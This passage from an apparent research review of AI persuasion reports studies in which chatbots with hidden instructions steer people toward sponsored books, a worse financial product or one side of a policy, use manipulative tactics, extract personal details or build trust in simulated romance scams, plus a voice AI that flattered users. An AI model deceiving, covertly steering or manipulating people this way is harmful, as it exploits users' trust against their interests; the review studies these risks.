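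Tailoring the evidence to the person may matter more for conspiracy theories than for ordinary politics. Someone who thinks a shooting was staged may rely on an obscure detail in a video that no general article mentions. Most objections to a new tax are common, so a decent leaflet can answer them in advance.

### Rapport and listening

The evidence that listening helps an AI persuade is weak. Deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction in the British study, and the motivational interviews that Argyle and colleagues tested were often the least effective format. In the debater study, human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts, but the comparison wasn't randomised because the persuaders chose their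 own approach.

Seeming human doesn't appear to help much either. People rated the slowed AI 7.5 points more human-like than the fast one, but it persuaded them less. Boissin, Costello and Alonso tested this directly with 955 people in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. They described the same kind of debunking chatbot as either an AI tool or a human expert, and gave some versions a human-like conversational tone. Neither change made a significant difference.

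Deep canvassing by humans has durably changed attitudes in field experiments, and none of this refutes that. A chatbot instructed to listen for a few minutes is a poor imitation of a volunteer on a doorstep. It also has no history with the person, and people may listen to a friend or their own doctor for reasons that an experiment with strangers can't capture.

### Rosenberg's feedback loop

Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist at the company Unanimous AI, thinks the main danger of conversational AI is its ability to adjust to a person's reactions. *The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023) compares a persuasive AI to a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and turns the heating up or down until the room reaches a target. In this comparison, the room is a person and the target is whatever a sponsor wants that person to believe or buy. The AI tries to persuade the person, observes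 the reaction, changes its tactics and tries again.

Rosenberg acknowledges that a skilled salesperson does this too, but expects AI to read reactions better, using tone of voice, faint changes in complexion and pupil size. A platform could also track over months whether someone responds better to statistics or to appeals to their insecurities. Conversational agents could therefore target individuals, whereas social media campaigns target broad groups. Rosenberg wants regulators to consider banning platforms from "closing the loop" around people to persuade them.

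The closest test of this idea comes from the part of the 2025 study that used a reward model, a program that scores possible replies. Hackenburg and colleagues trained theirs on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would persuade a person, given the conversation so far. At every turn, the AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score.

This procedure added 2.32 points for openly available models with only general training in conversation. For more advanced commercial models the average gain was 0.63 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. The 2.32-point gain came with 1.15 extra claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, those would explain only about 0.35 points, so choosing the replies seems to have done more than add facts.

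It is unclear whether the reward model did this by adapting to the person. It may simply have given higher scores to well-written replies that would have worked on anyone. Researchers could test this with a second reward model that isn't given the person's messages. If that model did just as well, the gain would have little to do with feedback.

If the loop works as Rosenberg describes, influence should build up over a conversation. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, checked this by asking people to rate their belief after every message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their belief, while the rest changed it a lot early on and then partly reverted, which doesn't look much like a steady build-up. But the analysis covered only 84 people, and most of the conversations were probably too short for an AI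 to learn much about anyone.

None of these experiments let the AI see the person's face or gave it months of data on what had worked before, so Rosenberg's most worrying cases remain untested. In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg (2026) extends the argument to smart glasses and adds that an AI could create an illusion of expertise with a "barrage of factual information". An AI can use that tactic without any feedback, and so far experiments support the tactic much better than they support the feedback loop.

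### Do people think it over?

In the Elaboration Likelihood Model, people change their minds either by weighing the arguments (the central route) or by relying on a shortcut, such as the speaker's credentials or the number of reasons offered (the peripheral route). A chat full of facts could persuade by either route.

The slowed AI was less persuasive, even though its messages were short and people had plenty of time to consider them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to think of counterarguments, which would point to the peripheral route. But opinions formed by that route should fade faster, and months later the AI had kept at least as large a share of its initial effect as the human persuaders had.

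*Just the facts* provides some support for the central route. The dialogues had larger effects on people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own view. Participants who felt persuaded also mostly credited the AI's evidence and reasoning, though people aren't always right about what changed their minds. The standard test for the central route is to give some people strong arguments and others weak ones, and to distract some people in each group. If people are weighing the arguments, distraction should reduce the persuasive advantage of strong arguments over weak ones.

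### More claims, less accuracy

Even people who weigh a claim carefully may have no way to check it during a chat. In the 2025 study, 81% of the AI's claims were accurate, but the instruction to use facts made the most persuasive models less accurate. Under this instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

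Hackenburg and colleagues also used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points and contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims also didn't add to persuasion once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed to keep producing facts runs short of true ones.

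Training open models on successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by nearly five percentage points without changing the models' persuasiveness, so the trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness looks at least partly avoidable. An honest campaign may lose very little persuasiveness if it can find enough true things to say.

The audience won't force a campaign to be honest, though. In the debater study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

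### Changing an opinion and getting someone to act

The chatbots that changed opinions most in the petition experiments did not collect the most signatures, and the effects of giving people information seem to explain why. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies in the second experiment. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best at increasing support for a petition but the worst at getting people to sign, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

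Across the 15 chatbot versions in the first experiment, how much people felt they had learned also correlated strongly with the change in support (0.87) but weakly and negatively with signing (−0.15). Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. Supporters who haven't got round to signing probably need a prompt to act, rather than the reasons a sceptic may need.

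All eight strategies worked, and the differences in signing were fairly small, so facts can still help prompt action. But a campaign that chooses its chatbot by how much it changes opinions could end up with the one that collects the fewest signatures.

A fundraising experiment in the debater study might seem to contradict this. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. In typed conversations, the canvassers and an AI, Claude Opus 4.6, each tried to persuade people to give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus. The AI was told to share concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

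Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers an extra 6.6 pence. With the AI, the share of people who gave was 6.0 percentage points higher, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers and more helpful in planning how to act. These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

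Unlike facts about the issue, facts about what a donation achieves give people a reason to act now, which may explain why an information-heavy approach did well here and poorly with petitions. The comparison is limited because typing to strangers may not show canvassers at their best, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is an easy decision. The experiment also didn't test a slowed AI or a leaflet, so it can't show whether throughput produced the extra donations or whether a page of the same facts would have raised as much.

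### Could a longer text do the same?

A one-way text would have to be long to match the information in a chat. The unrestricted AI in the debater study wrote six or seven replies of about 294 words each. Together they contained 37 claims in roughly 1,900 words, about the length of a magazine article. The slowed AI made more claims per word, but only 12 in total, in about 350 words. So the total amount of information seems to matter more than the number of claims per word.

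Earlier research on genetically modified food also suggests that written text could be as persuasive as a chat. Rebuttals of common objections made people's attitudes to the food much more favourable, whether they saw all the rebuttals at once or picked the relevant ones from a chatbot.

However, the chat's advantage may not come entirely from using more words. The slowed AI moved opinion by nearly ten points with about 350 words, while the 200-word messages in the 2025 study moved it by about seven. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and topics.

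A direct test would randomly assign people to one of four groups on the same issue:

- A live chat with an AI.
- A 200-word text.
- A well-edited text as long as the AI's side of a typical chat, with the same number of claims.
- The AI's side of another participant's chat, shown one message at a time at the original pace.

Psychologists call the last arrangement a yoked control. It keeps the words, claims and timing of a real conversation, but the replies are no longer tailored to the person reading them. The researchers would have to edit out phrases such as "you mentioned your daughter", which would make no sense to the new reader.

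Suppose the live chat moves opinion by 10 points and the short text by 7. Other results would then point to different explanations:

| Long text | Another person's chat | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | The information does the work, and a campaign doesn't need a chatbot |
| 7 | 10 | Short instalments help people take the information in |
| 7 | 7 | Taking part, or getting replies to one's own points, does the work |
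| 10 | 7 | The information does the work, but only in a well-organised form |

The researchers should record how long people spend reading, without forcing them to finish, to see whether the long text fails only among people who skim it. They would need about as many people as Argyle and colleagues had, roughly 1,800 in four groups, to detect even half of the three-point gap. Offering everyone a real petition to sign would also help.

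## Manipulation, hidden advertising and scams in conversation

Most of the chatbots described so far argued for a policy or a charity, and the people they persuaded had little to lose. Sellers and fraudsters often have to hide their aims, and their success can cost the other person money. Conversational AI can steer people in these cases too, sometimes by a wide margin. It is less clear whether it works better than one-way messages, because studies of scams mostly compare AI with human persuaders.

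### A hidden goal against one-sided cards

In the Google DeepMind experiment, Akbulut and colleagues compared hidden steering in a chat with a static set of cards. They recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. About a third of them turned over six cards, which together favoured one side of a choice. The others chatted for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model with secret instructions to push one side. The researchers also instructed the model to use manipulative tactics in half of these chats, and not to deceive the person or invent facts in the other half.

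Each participant did one of three tasks:

- In the policy task, people rated a national policy. They could then sign a petition and donate some of a small bonus to a campaign group.
- In the finance task, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a bonus on their choice.
- In the health task, they chose between two food supplements. They could then ask to see a health adviser and trade some of their bonus for a trial supply.

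The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, but participants didn't know this when they made their choices. The table shows the share of participants who chose what the cards or the model promoted. An asterisk marks a reliable difference from the cards.

| Measure | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55%* | 56%* |
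| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46%* | 49%* |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39%* | 40%* |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42%* | 49%* |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62%* | 65%* |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60%* | 62%* |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50%* | 59% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
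| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

A view counted as strengthened only if it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

Both versions of the AI beat the cards on six of the eight policy and finance measures. In health, the AI's only reliable advantage was that the manipulative version got more people to switch supplements. The version without instructions to manipulate strengthened people's views less often than the cards did.

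The gaps in finance are large partly because the cards worked poorly there, strengthening only 17% of views, compared with 47% in policy and 58% in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that chatting also helped people understand the technical details of the funds. Six cards of two or three sentences each probably contained much less argument than a chat of five or more turns, so differences in length could explain some of the AI's advantage here, as they could in the political experiments.

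Participants in the health task found the chatbot more repetitive, less knowledgeable and less helpful than participants in the other tasks did. The researchers suspect that safety training on health topics kept the model close to the supplied information and made it dull to talk to.

Participants in India gave different results from those in the UK and the US on 22 of 24 comparisons. For instance, they were more willing to act on policy and health, but fewer of them strengthened their views. However, the researchers pooled the card and chat groups for this analysis. The differences may reflect how willing people in each country are to sign or donate, regardless of what persuaded them.

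### Did the manipulation do the work?

Akbulut and colleagues use "propensity" for how often a model uses manipulative tactics and "efficacy" for how well it changes beliefs or actions. In the policy chats, instructing the model to manipulate raised propensity from 8.8% to 30.3% of replies, but efficacy rose by less than four percentage points on every policy measure.

Across all three tasks, the two versions of the AI differed reliably on three of the 12 measures. The manipulative version strengthened more people's views in finance and health, and got more people to switch views in health. Manipulation may have caused these gains, but the researchers counted tactics only in the policy chats, so it's unclear how much more manipulation there was in the finance and health chats. Participants also rated the manipulative version in health as more knowledgeable (3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.8)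 and more helpful, so it may have done better there because they found it a better adviser.

Some tactics may backfire. In policy chats, people changed their views less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged some group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are correlations, and a model may well appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

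The tactic counts are also rough. The AI judge's labels matched experts' labels on 95% of clear-cut examples, but matched human raters' labels on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult cases. The same judge scored both versions, so the difference between their counts is more reliable than either count.

On policy, then, most of the persuasion probably came from one-sided argument. The experiment didn't include an honest advocate, so we can't tell whether one would have been as persuasive. Even the version told not to deceive hid its goal and used manipulative tactics fairly often. If those tactics occurred independently from one reply to the next, about 37% of its five-reply chats would contain at least one, compared with 84% for the manipulative version.

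### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes a shopping experiment in which 2,012 American e-book readers picked a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading AI models. One group knew that the chatbot was promoting products. The software treated a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so a person unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

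| How the shop promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy in spotting the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listing them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

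People named the books they thought were promoted, and the last column gives the average share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot without labels noticed any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it favoured.

Moving from a search page to a chatbot added 4.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models' persuasiveness, rather than the chat format, drove the effect.

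But the researchers didn't test a search page with persuasive descriptions, and such a page could do much of what the chatbots did. The chatbots wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They also attached caveats to the unsponsored books or described them flatly, and these two tactics had the strongest association with people choosing a sponsored book. Linking a book to the reader's own tastes had the third strongest. A shop would need to know something about the customer to do that, and a chat is an easy way to find out. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these associations don't prove that any of the tactics worked.

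#### Labels and concealment

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The standard errors are compatible with anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of one. Even after a 12-point drop, people would still have chosen sponsored books far more often with the labelled chatbot than with the neutral one. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels but didn't connect them with the way the chatbot was arguing. Some people may also have seen the label and chosen the book anyway because they liked the sound of it, which would not mean the disclosure had failed.

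A persuasive chatbot instructed to be subtle used fewer caveats and wrote more evenly about the other books, but it kept only about 40% of the advantage that open persuasion had over neutral descriptions. A shop that faced no penalty for obvious persuasion would therefore have little reason to hide it. These comparisons are slightly less reliable than the others because the researchers ran the labelled and concealed versions about two weeks after the first three.

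The concealed chatbot still did much better than the stealth chatbot that Velez and colleagues used to promote basic income. Few people have firm opinions about a novel they have never heard of, so a little persuasion may be enough to sway them.

#### Did people regret their choice?

After choosing, people could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no reliable difference between the groups, so people seemed to value the books they had been talked into about as much as the others. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each group that had used a persuasive chatbot. It fell by 1.2 points in the search group, which could be due to chance.

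The labels made no difference to this drop. People who knew about the sponsorship from the start changed their minds about as often as people who had just found out. Perhaps the explanation afterwards, which described the study as research on AI persuasion, bothered participants more than the sponsorship did.

### Advice to buy the worse product

The sponsored books were selected at random and were no worse than the rest, so readers who were steered toward them lost little. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) designed a choice in which one option was worse. People paid a fixed sum into a fund six times and chose between two providers that tracked the same imaginary share index. One provider charged 2 units per payment and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and 3%.

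For someone paying in 100 units at a time, the calculation is as follows:

- With the first provider, 98 units are invested and the person keeps 91% of the result, equivalent to 89.2 units growing without further charges.
- With the second, 94 units are invested and the person keeps 97%, equivalent to 91.2 units.

The second provider is therefore about 2% better for this person, no matter how the market performs. For payments of 66 units or less, the first provider is better.

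A chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, then promoted one of the two providers, chosen at random. Its instructions contained no persuasive tactics. Some investors instead had human advisers, who earned a commission if the investor chose the provider they promoted.

| Source of advice | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
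|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without professional training | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better provider. The chatbot's promotion was almost as effective for the worse provider, multiplying the odds that people chose it by 3.3, compared with 3.9 for the better provider. The model was capable of giving good advice, since it picked the better provider in 99% of trials when the researchers simply asked for it.

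Investors could have checked the chatbot's advice with a simple sum. At 100 units per payment, the charges add up to 11% for one provider and 9% for the other. Even so, about two-thirds of those the chatbot steered towards the worse provider chose it.

Knowing about the conflict of interest didn't protect investors either. In the bank version, they knew that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus depending on their choice. They didn't know which choice would earn the bonus, so they could become more suspicious in general but couldn't tell which provider to distrust. A more specific disclosure might have worked better.

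The chatbot also beat a small group of people who said they worked as financial advisers, though by a smaller margin than it beat the untrained people. Greubel and colleagues did not test an advertisement or a printed recommendation. The decision was so confusing that a single sentence naming the wrong provider might also have misled many people.

### Scams

#### Getting people to reveal personal details

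*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) comes closest to comparing a scam-like conversation with a static request. The researchers randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots that answered everyday questions. Most of the chatbots also had hidden instructions to collect personal information. In the two groups that disclosed the most, 97.5% and 93% of people revealed something about themselves. Another 50 people saw an optional form promising a more personal service, and 24% of them filled in at least part of it.

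This comparison is biased in the chatbots' favour. The researchers recruited the form group separately and compared it with the two most successful of their nine malicious chatbots. The form also had a button for skipping it, whereas a person in a chat has to ignore a question or refuse to answer. The gap is so large that a fairer test would probably still find some of it, but its size is not a reliable measure of the chatbots' advantage.

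The differences between the chatbots are more informative, because that part of the study was randomised. Chatbots that asked bluntly collected the most details, but many people felt interrogated and gave false answers. Sympathetic chatbots collected less, though still far more than an ordinary chatbot. People trusted them as much as the ordinary one and were no more likely to report lying to them. Rapport did little to change political opinions in the experiments on what makes a chat persuasive, but it seems to matter more when the aim is to make someone less wary.

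#### Romance scams

In a romance-baiting scam, criminals build rapport with someone online over weeks or months and then steer them into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) simulated the rapport-building stage. For a week, 22 volunteers each texted with two partners, one human and one AI, believing both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers and the human partners 18%. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

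The study compares AI with humans, so it can't show whether a conversation is more effective than a one-way message. It is also tiny. The percentages correspond to ten people and four people, and another ten volunteers had dropped out. The two partners recommended different apps, one for productivity and one for puzzles, and some people may have preferred the productivity app regardless of who recommended it.

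The human partners came from a university and had six hours of training. They texted as part of their regular work so that they would be consistently available. They lacked the months of practice that real scammers have and the desperation of people forced to do the work. Volunteers sent most of their messages to the AI, and one described it as a very good listener. The AI also tried to restart the chat after long silences, which may have won it some of the trust.

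A few volunteers wondered whether they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them accepted an excuse and carried on. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 identified it correctly. People had evidently failed to put the clues together while they were enjoying the conversation.

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of whom had been trafficked. All 34 interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they had used it daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Trafficked workers still cost less than AI models, and managers kept the final stage, when the victim hands over money, for their most skilled staff.

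#### Scam calls and simulated victims

Evidence on voice scams is thinner. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), participants played company employees and took phone calls from an AI that tried to get confidential information. (Vishing is voice phishing, or fraud by phone.) According to *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of synthetic voices, the AI callers obtained sensitive information at substantial rates. But the secrets were fictional, and employees might be more careful with a real customer's data. The 2024 experiment doesn't appear to have included a recorded call for comparison.

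*The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) uses AI models as both scammers and victims, which avoids the ethical problem of deceiving people. Its researchers acknowledge that simulated victims can't fully reproduce the unpredictability of real people. The same doubt applies to all simulated persuasion. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with an AI, the share of replies containing manipulative tactics roughly doubled, to 64.5% with the manipulative instructions and 22.3% without them.

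None of these studies randomly assigned people to a scam conversation or a one-way scam message. Such an experiment would also miss the way many scams work, because criminals use the two formats in sequence. In the operations that Gressel and colleagues investigated, workers sent large numbers of opening messages, such as texts that seemed to have reached the wrong number. They then spent weeks talking to the people who replied and seemed lonely or well off. The opening messages are only needed to find those people, so they can fail with almost everyone else. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on making contact and building trust, the stages that conversational AI could most easily take over.

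## Phone calls: recorded messages, human callers and AI voices

Almost all the experiments described so far used typed chat, but the rules on automated persuasion were mostly written for phone calls. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to a recorded call or an AI conversation by phone, so the comparison depends on separate evidence about recordings, human callers and AI voices. Recorded calls have had little effect on voters, and good human callers have had more. AI voices can change the opinions of people who agree to talk to them, but results are mixed among people who didn't ask for the call.

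### Recorded calls

In March 2006 Don Willett, a judge on the Texas Supreme Court, faced a challenger in the Republican primary. Governor Rick Perry, who was very popular with Republican voters, recorded a message supporting Willett, and the campaign let researchers decide at random who would get it. J-PAL's *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?* summarises the trial, which Daron Shaw, Donald Green, James Gimpel and Alan Gerber published in 2012. (J-PAL is a research centre that specialises in randomised trials.)

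Ballots are secret, so the researchers measured vote choice by randomising 1,597 whole precincts and comparing the official results in those that got the call with those that didn't. In the other precincts they randomised 170,927 households and looked up who had voted. Each call cost about five cents. The calls didn't significantly raise turnout or Willett's margin, although both estimates were slightly positive.

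The call reached 85% of its targets, so poor delivery doesn't explain this result. But only 31% picked up the phone, while 54% got the message on their answering machine, as the campaign intended by calling in the middle of the day. A campaign that switched from recordings to AI conversations would lose everyone who got the message by machine, more than half of the people this call reached.

Recorded calls may still have a small effect. *Large-Scale Evidence for the Effectiveness of Partisan GOTV Robo Calls* (Kling and Stratmann, 2022) describes a large trial of get-out-the-vote (GOTV) calls during the 2014 US midterm elections. The calls produced three extra votes per thousand people called. Three additional calls raised the figure to seven per thousand, but the effect was no longer statistically significant in a group that got six calls.

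Most earlier research, including a 2013 review by Green, Mary McGrath and Peter Aronow, had found that recorded calls had little or no effect on turnout. That is compatible with a gain of three votes per thousand, because a simple trial would need several hundred thousand people in each group to detect a gain that small reliably, and few trials are that big. Recorded calls probably raise turnout, but by too little for most experiments to detect.

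### Human callers and turnout

A human caller differs from a recording in more than interactivity. People may find it rude to hang up on a person, or care what the caller thinks of them. *Get-Out-the-Vote Phone Calls* (Ha and Karlan, 2008) came closer to isolating the effect of the exchange by having one commercial phone bank use three scripts. Its callers phoned registered voters in North Carolina and Missouri in the week before the November 2004 election.

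The standard script had one exchange with the voter, a longer script had two, and the longest had three because it also asked people to get their neighbours to vote. The table gives the effects for people the callers reached, alongside results from earlier trials that Ha and Karlan cite.

| Type of call | Effect on turnout, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Professional callers with a standard script, earlier trials | Mostly 0.4–0.5 |
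| Ha and Karlan, one exchange | 1.0 |
| Ha and Karlan, two exchanges | 3.3 |
| Ha and Karlan, three exchanges | 1.3 |
| Volunteers, earlier trials | 2.3–4.6 |
| Professionals with a conversational script and careful pacing | About 5 |

The last row comes from a trial that David Nickerson published in 2007. Professional callers are usually the least effective, but those in this trial did well when they spoke slowly, paused and invited replies. Volunteers lost their usual advantage when their calls were less conversational. Ha and Karlan concluded that the quality of the call matters more than who makes it.

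Ha and Karlan had expected each additional exchange to help, but the result for the three-exchange script didn't match that expectation. They suspect that the request about neighbours distracted from the main message. The gap between the two longer scripts is uncertain, though. After the researchers adjusted for past voting, age and other traits, the estimates were 2.3 points for two exchanges and 1.9 for three. The longer scripts also said more than the standard one, so this trial has the same problem as the comparisons of long chats with short texts.

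These effects look much larger than the three extra votes per thousand from recorded calls, partly because the researchers counted differently. Kling and Stratmann counted everyone who was called, while the table counts only people who were reached, about a third of those on Ha and Karlan's lists. Turnout was 63.1% among everyone assigned to a live call and 62.8% in the control group, which is also three extra votes per thousand. The two-exchange script added about nine. The trials covered different elections and kinds of voters, so the comparison is rough, but a routine human call may be hardly better than a recording when unanswered calls are included.

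### Human callers and vote choice

Reminding someone to vote is easier than changing whom they vote for. The best evidence on changing people's choice comes from Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign, which *Persuasion and Persistence* (Nickerson, 2025) describes. Over about a month in early 2012, volunteers dialled 345,481 numbers in 19 competitive states and completed 54,649 calls, or 16%. Two to five days later, a separate call centre that did not know about the experiment surveyed some of the people on the volunteers' list and some from a matched control group.

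Among people who named one of the two candidates, 48.1% of the treatment group and 46.0% of the control group chose Obama. Volunteers had reached only 38% of the treatment group's survey respondents, so the effect on those they reached was larger, about 5 points. With a standard error of 2.1 points, anything from 1 to 9 points is plausible. Nickerson notes that other evidence for such large effects from volunteers is weaker.

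About 80% of the effect remained after six to ten weeks, but a survey at 12 weeks found none. Effects on opinion rarely disappear that suddenly. If the later surveys were as imprecise as the first, a gradual decline could easily have produced the same pattern.

The calls contained surprisingly little conversation. The volunteer asked whom the person supported and how certain they were. Unless the person was completely certain of either candidate, the volunteer then read out campaign talking points, preferably the ones the volunteer believed in most, before thanking the person and hanging up. Callers mostly kept to the script, so rebuttals of people's own objections probably explain little of the effect. A volunteer reading a short message to someone who isn't sure may be enough to produce it.

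A machine reading the same message might do worse because people hang up on machines more readily. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) cites research from 2000 in which 24% of people broke off a survey run by an automated voice system with fixed menus, compared with 2% with a human interviewer. The biggest unknown in applying the human trials to AI is probably whether people treat a modern AI voice more like those older systems or more like a human interviewer.

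### AI voices in experiments

In the largest experiment with AI voices, *The Sound of Persuasion*, researchers at Brigham Young University had 4,300 people talk by phone with lifelike AI agents. The agents all had the same instructions, to change the person's view on a political topic, and were randomly assigned a male- or female-sounding voice. Overall, the voice's gender made no difference to persuasion. But arguing for positions that clashed with gender stereotypes made female-sounding voices less persuasive and had no such effect on male-sounding ones.

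So a voice can affect how people receive an argument in ways that wouldn't show up in a typed chat. But comparing two AI voices can't show how either compares with a recording.

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, measured the effect of talking to an AI. They asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most participants then spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes through a web page, and either side could interrupt. In two groups, the researchers told the AI which position to hold but didn't tell it to persuade anyone. In a third, they gave it no position. The control group recorded their own views aloud, so the results don't just reflect the effect of thinking about the subject.

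| Position given to the AI | Shift compared with the control group, as a share of the scale | Conversations in which the AI offered new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 9.6% towards "not far enough" | 98% |
| Feminism has gone too far | 3.8% towards "too far" | 88% |
| None | 3.7% towards "not far enough" | 73% |

The largest of these shifts is close to the roughly ten points that typed chats with GPT-4o produced in the British political experiments, even though nobody had asked this AI to be persuasive. The topics and questions differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence. At the least, AI can persuade people who hear its arguments instead of reading them.

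The AI without a position also shifted opinion in one direction, even though its instructions were neutral. An organisation that wants a neutral voice agent therefore can't rely on neutral instructions alone, whereas it can check a recording for bias before sending it. Frantzi and colleagues attribute the shift to tendencies the model acquired in training, but acknowledge that social pressure may have contributed, since people may have felt more comfortable expressing support for feminism. The study covers one topic and one model, since retired, and measured opinions only straight after the conversation.

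The AI was much worse at arguing that feminism had gone too far. When it argued this to people who disagreed, it engaged with their stated reasons in 24.5% of conversations and often changed the subject. When it argued the opposite position, it engaged with 82.7% of opponents' reasons. This fits the idea that answering objections helps an AI persuade. But good arguments for the "too far" position may be scarcer, or harder for this model to produce, which would explain both the low engagement and the smaller effect.

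Flattery didn't seem to change people's opinions more. In around nine out of ten conversations, the AI agreed with people or softened its disagreement so much that it barely challenged them. People in those conversations felt more persuaded and enjoyed them more, but their opinions changed no more than other people's. The researchers didn't randomise the flattery, so this is only a correlation.

Moore and colleagues also tested audio with 24 people. Beliefs moved significantly further after spoken persuasion by GPT-5 than after chats about unrelated topics. However, participants could read a transcript while they listened, so the text may have influenced them as much as the audio did. The sample was also far too small to show whether speech is more or less persuasive than text.

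### The limit on speaking speed

Much of the AI's advantage over elite debaters in typed conversation disappeared when researchers limited how much it wrote and how fast. A phone call imposes a similar limit on everyone. The unrestricted AI in that study sent about 6.5 replies of 294 words each. At a speaking pace of 150 words a minute, they would take this long to say aloud:

| What the persuader says | Words | Time to speak it |
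|---|---|---|
| All the unrestricted AI's replies | About 1,900 | 13 minutes |
| All the slowed AI's replies | About 350 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| A 200-word message | 200 | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| A typical short recording | 75 | 30 seconds |

The median typed conversation lasted 14 minutes. If the AI had spoken its replies in that time, the other person would have had about a minute to talk, and few people would stay on the line for such a call.

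In the feminism experiment, the two sides of a spoken conversation together said about 1,310 words in 10.4 minutes, or 126 words a minute. At that pace, a 14-minute call would contain about 1,770 words. If the AI did two-thirds of the talking and made as many claims per word as it did in writing, it would make about 23 claims instead of 37.

A human persuader would gain from speaking instead of typing. The debaters' typed replies averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds, but a person can say nearly 240 words in that time. The AI's lead over skilled humans could therefore shrink considerably by phone. This is an inference from typed conversations, and a spoken experiment could prove it wrong. For instance, people can skim a 294-word reply, so those reading the AI's messages may not have taken in all 37 claims.

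The same reasoning doesn't favor recorded calls, which are also limited by speaking speed and which few people would listen to for ten minutes. If persuasion depends on the amount of information, an AI that keeps someone talking should still be much more persuasive than a 30-second message, though getting the person to stay on the line is the harder problem.

### Sales and debt-collection calls

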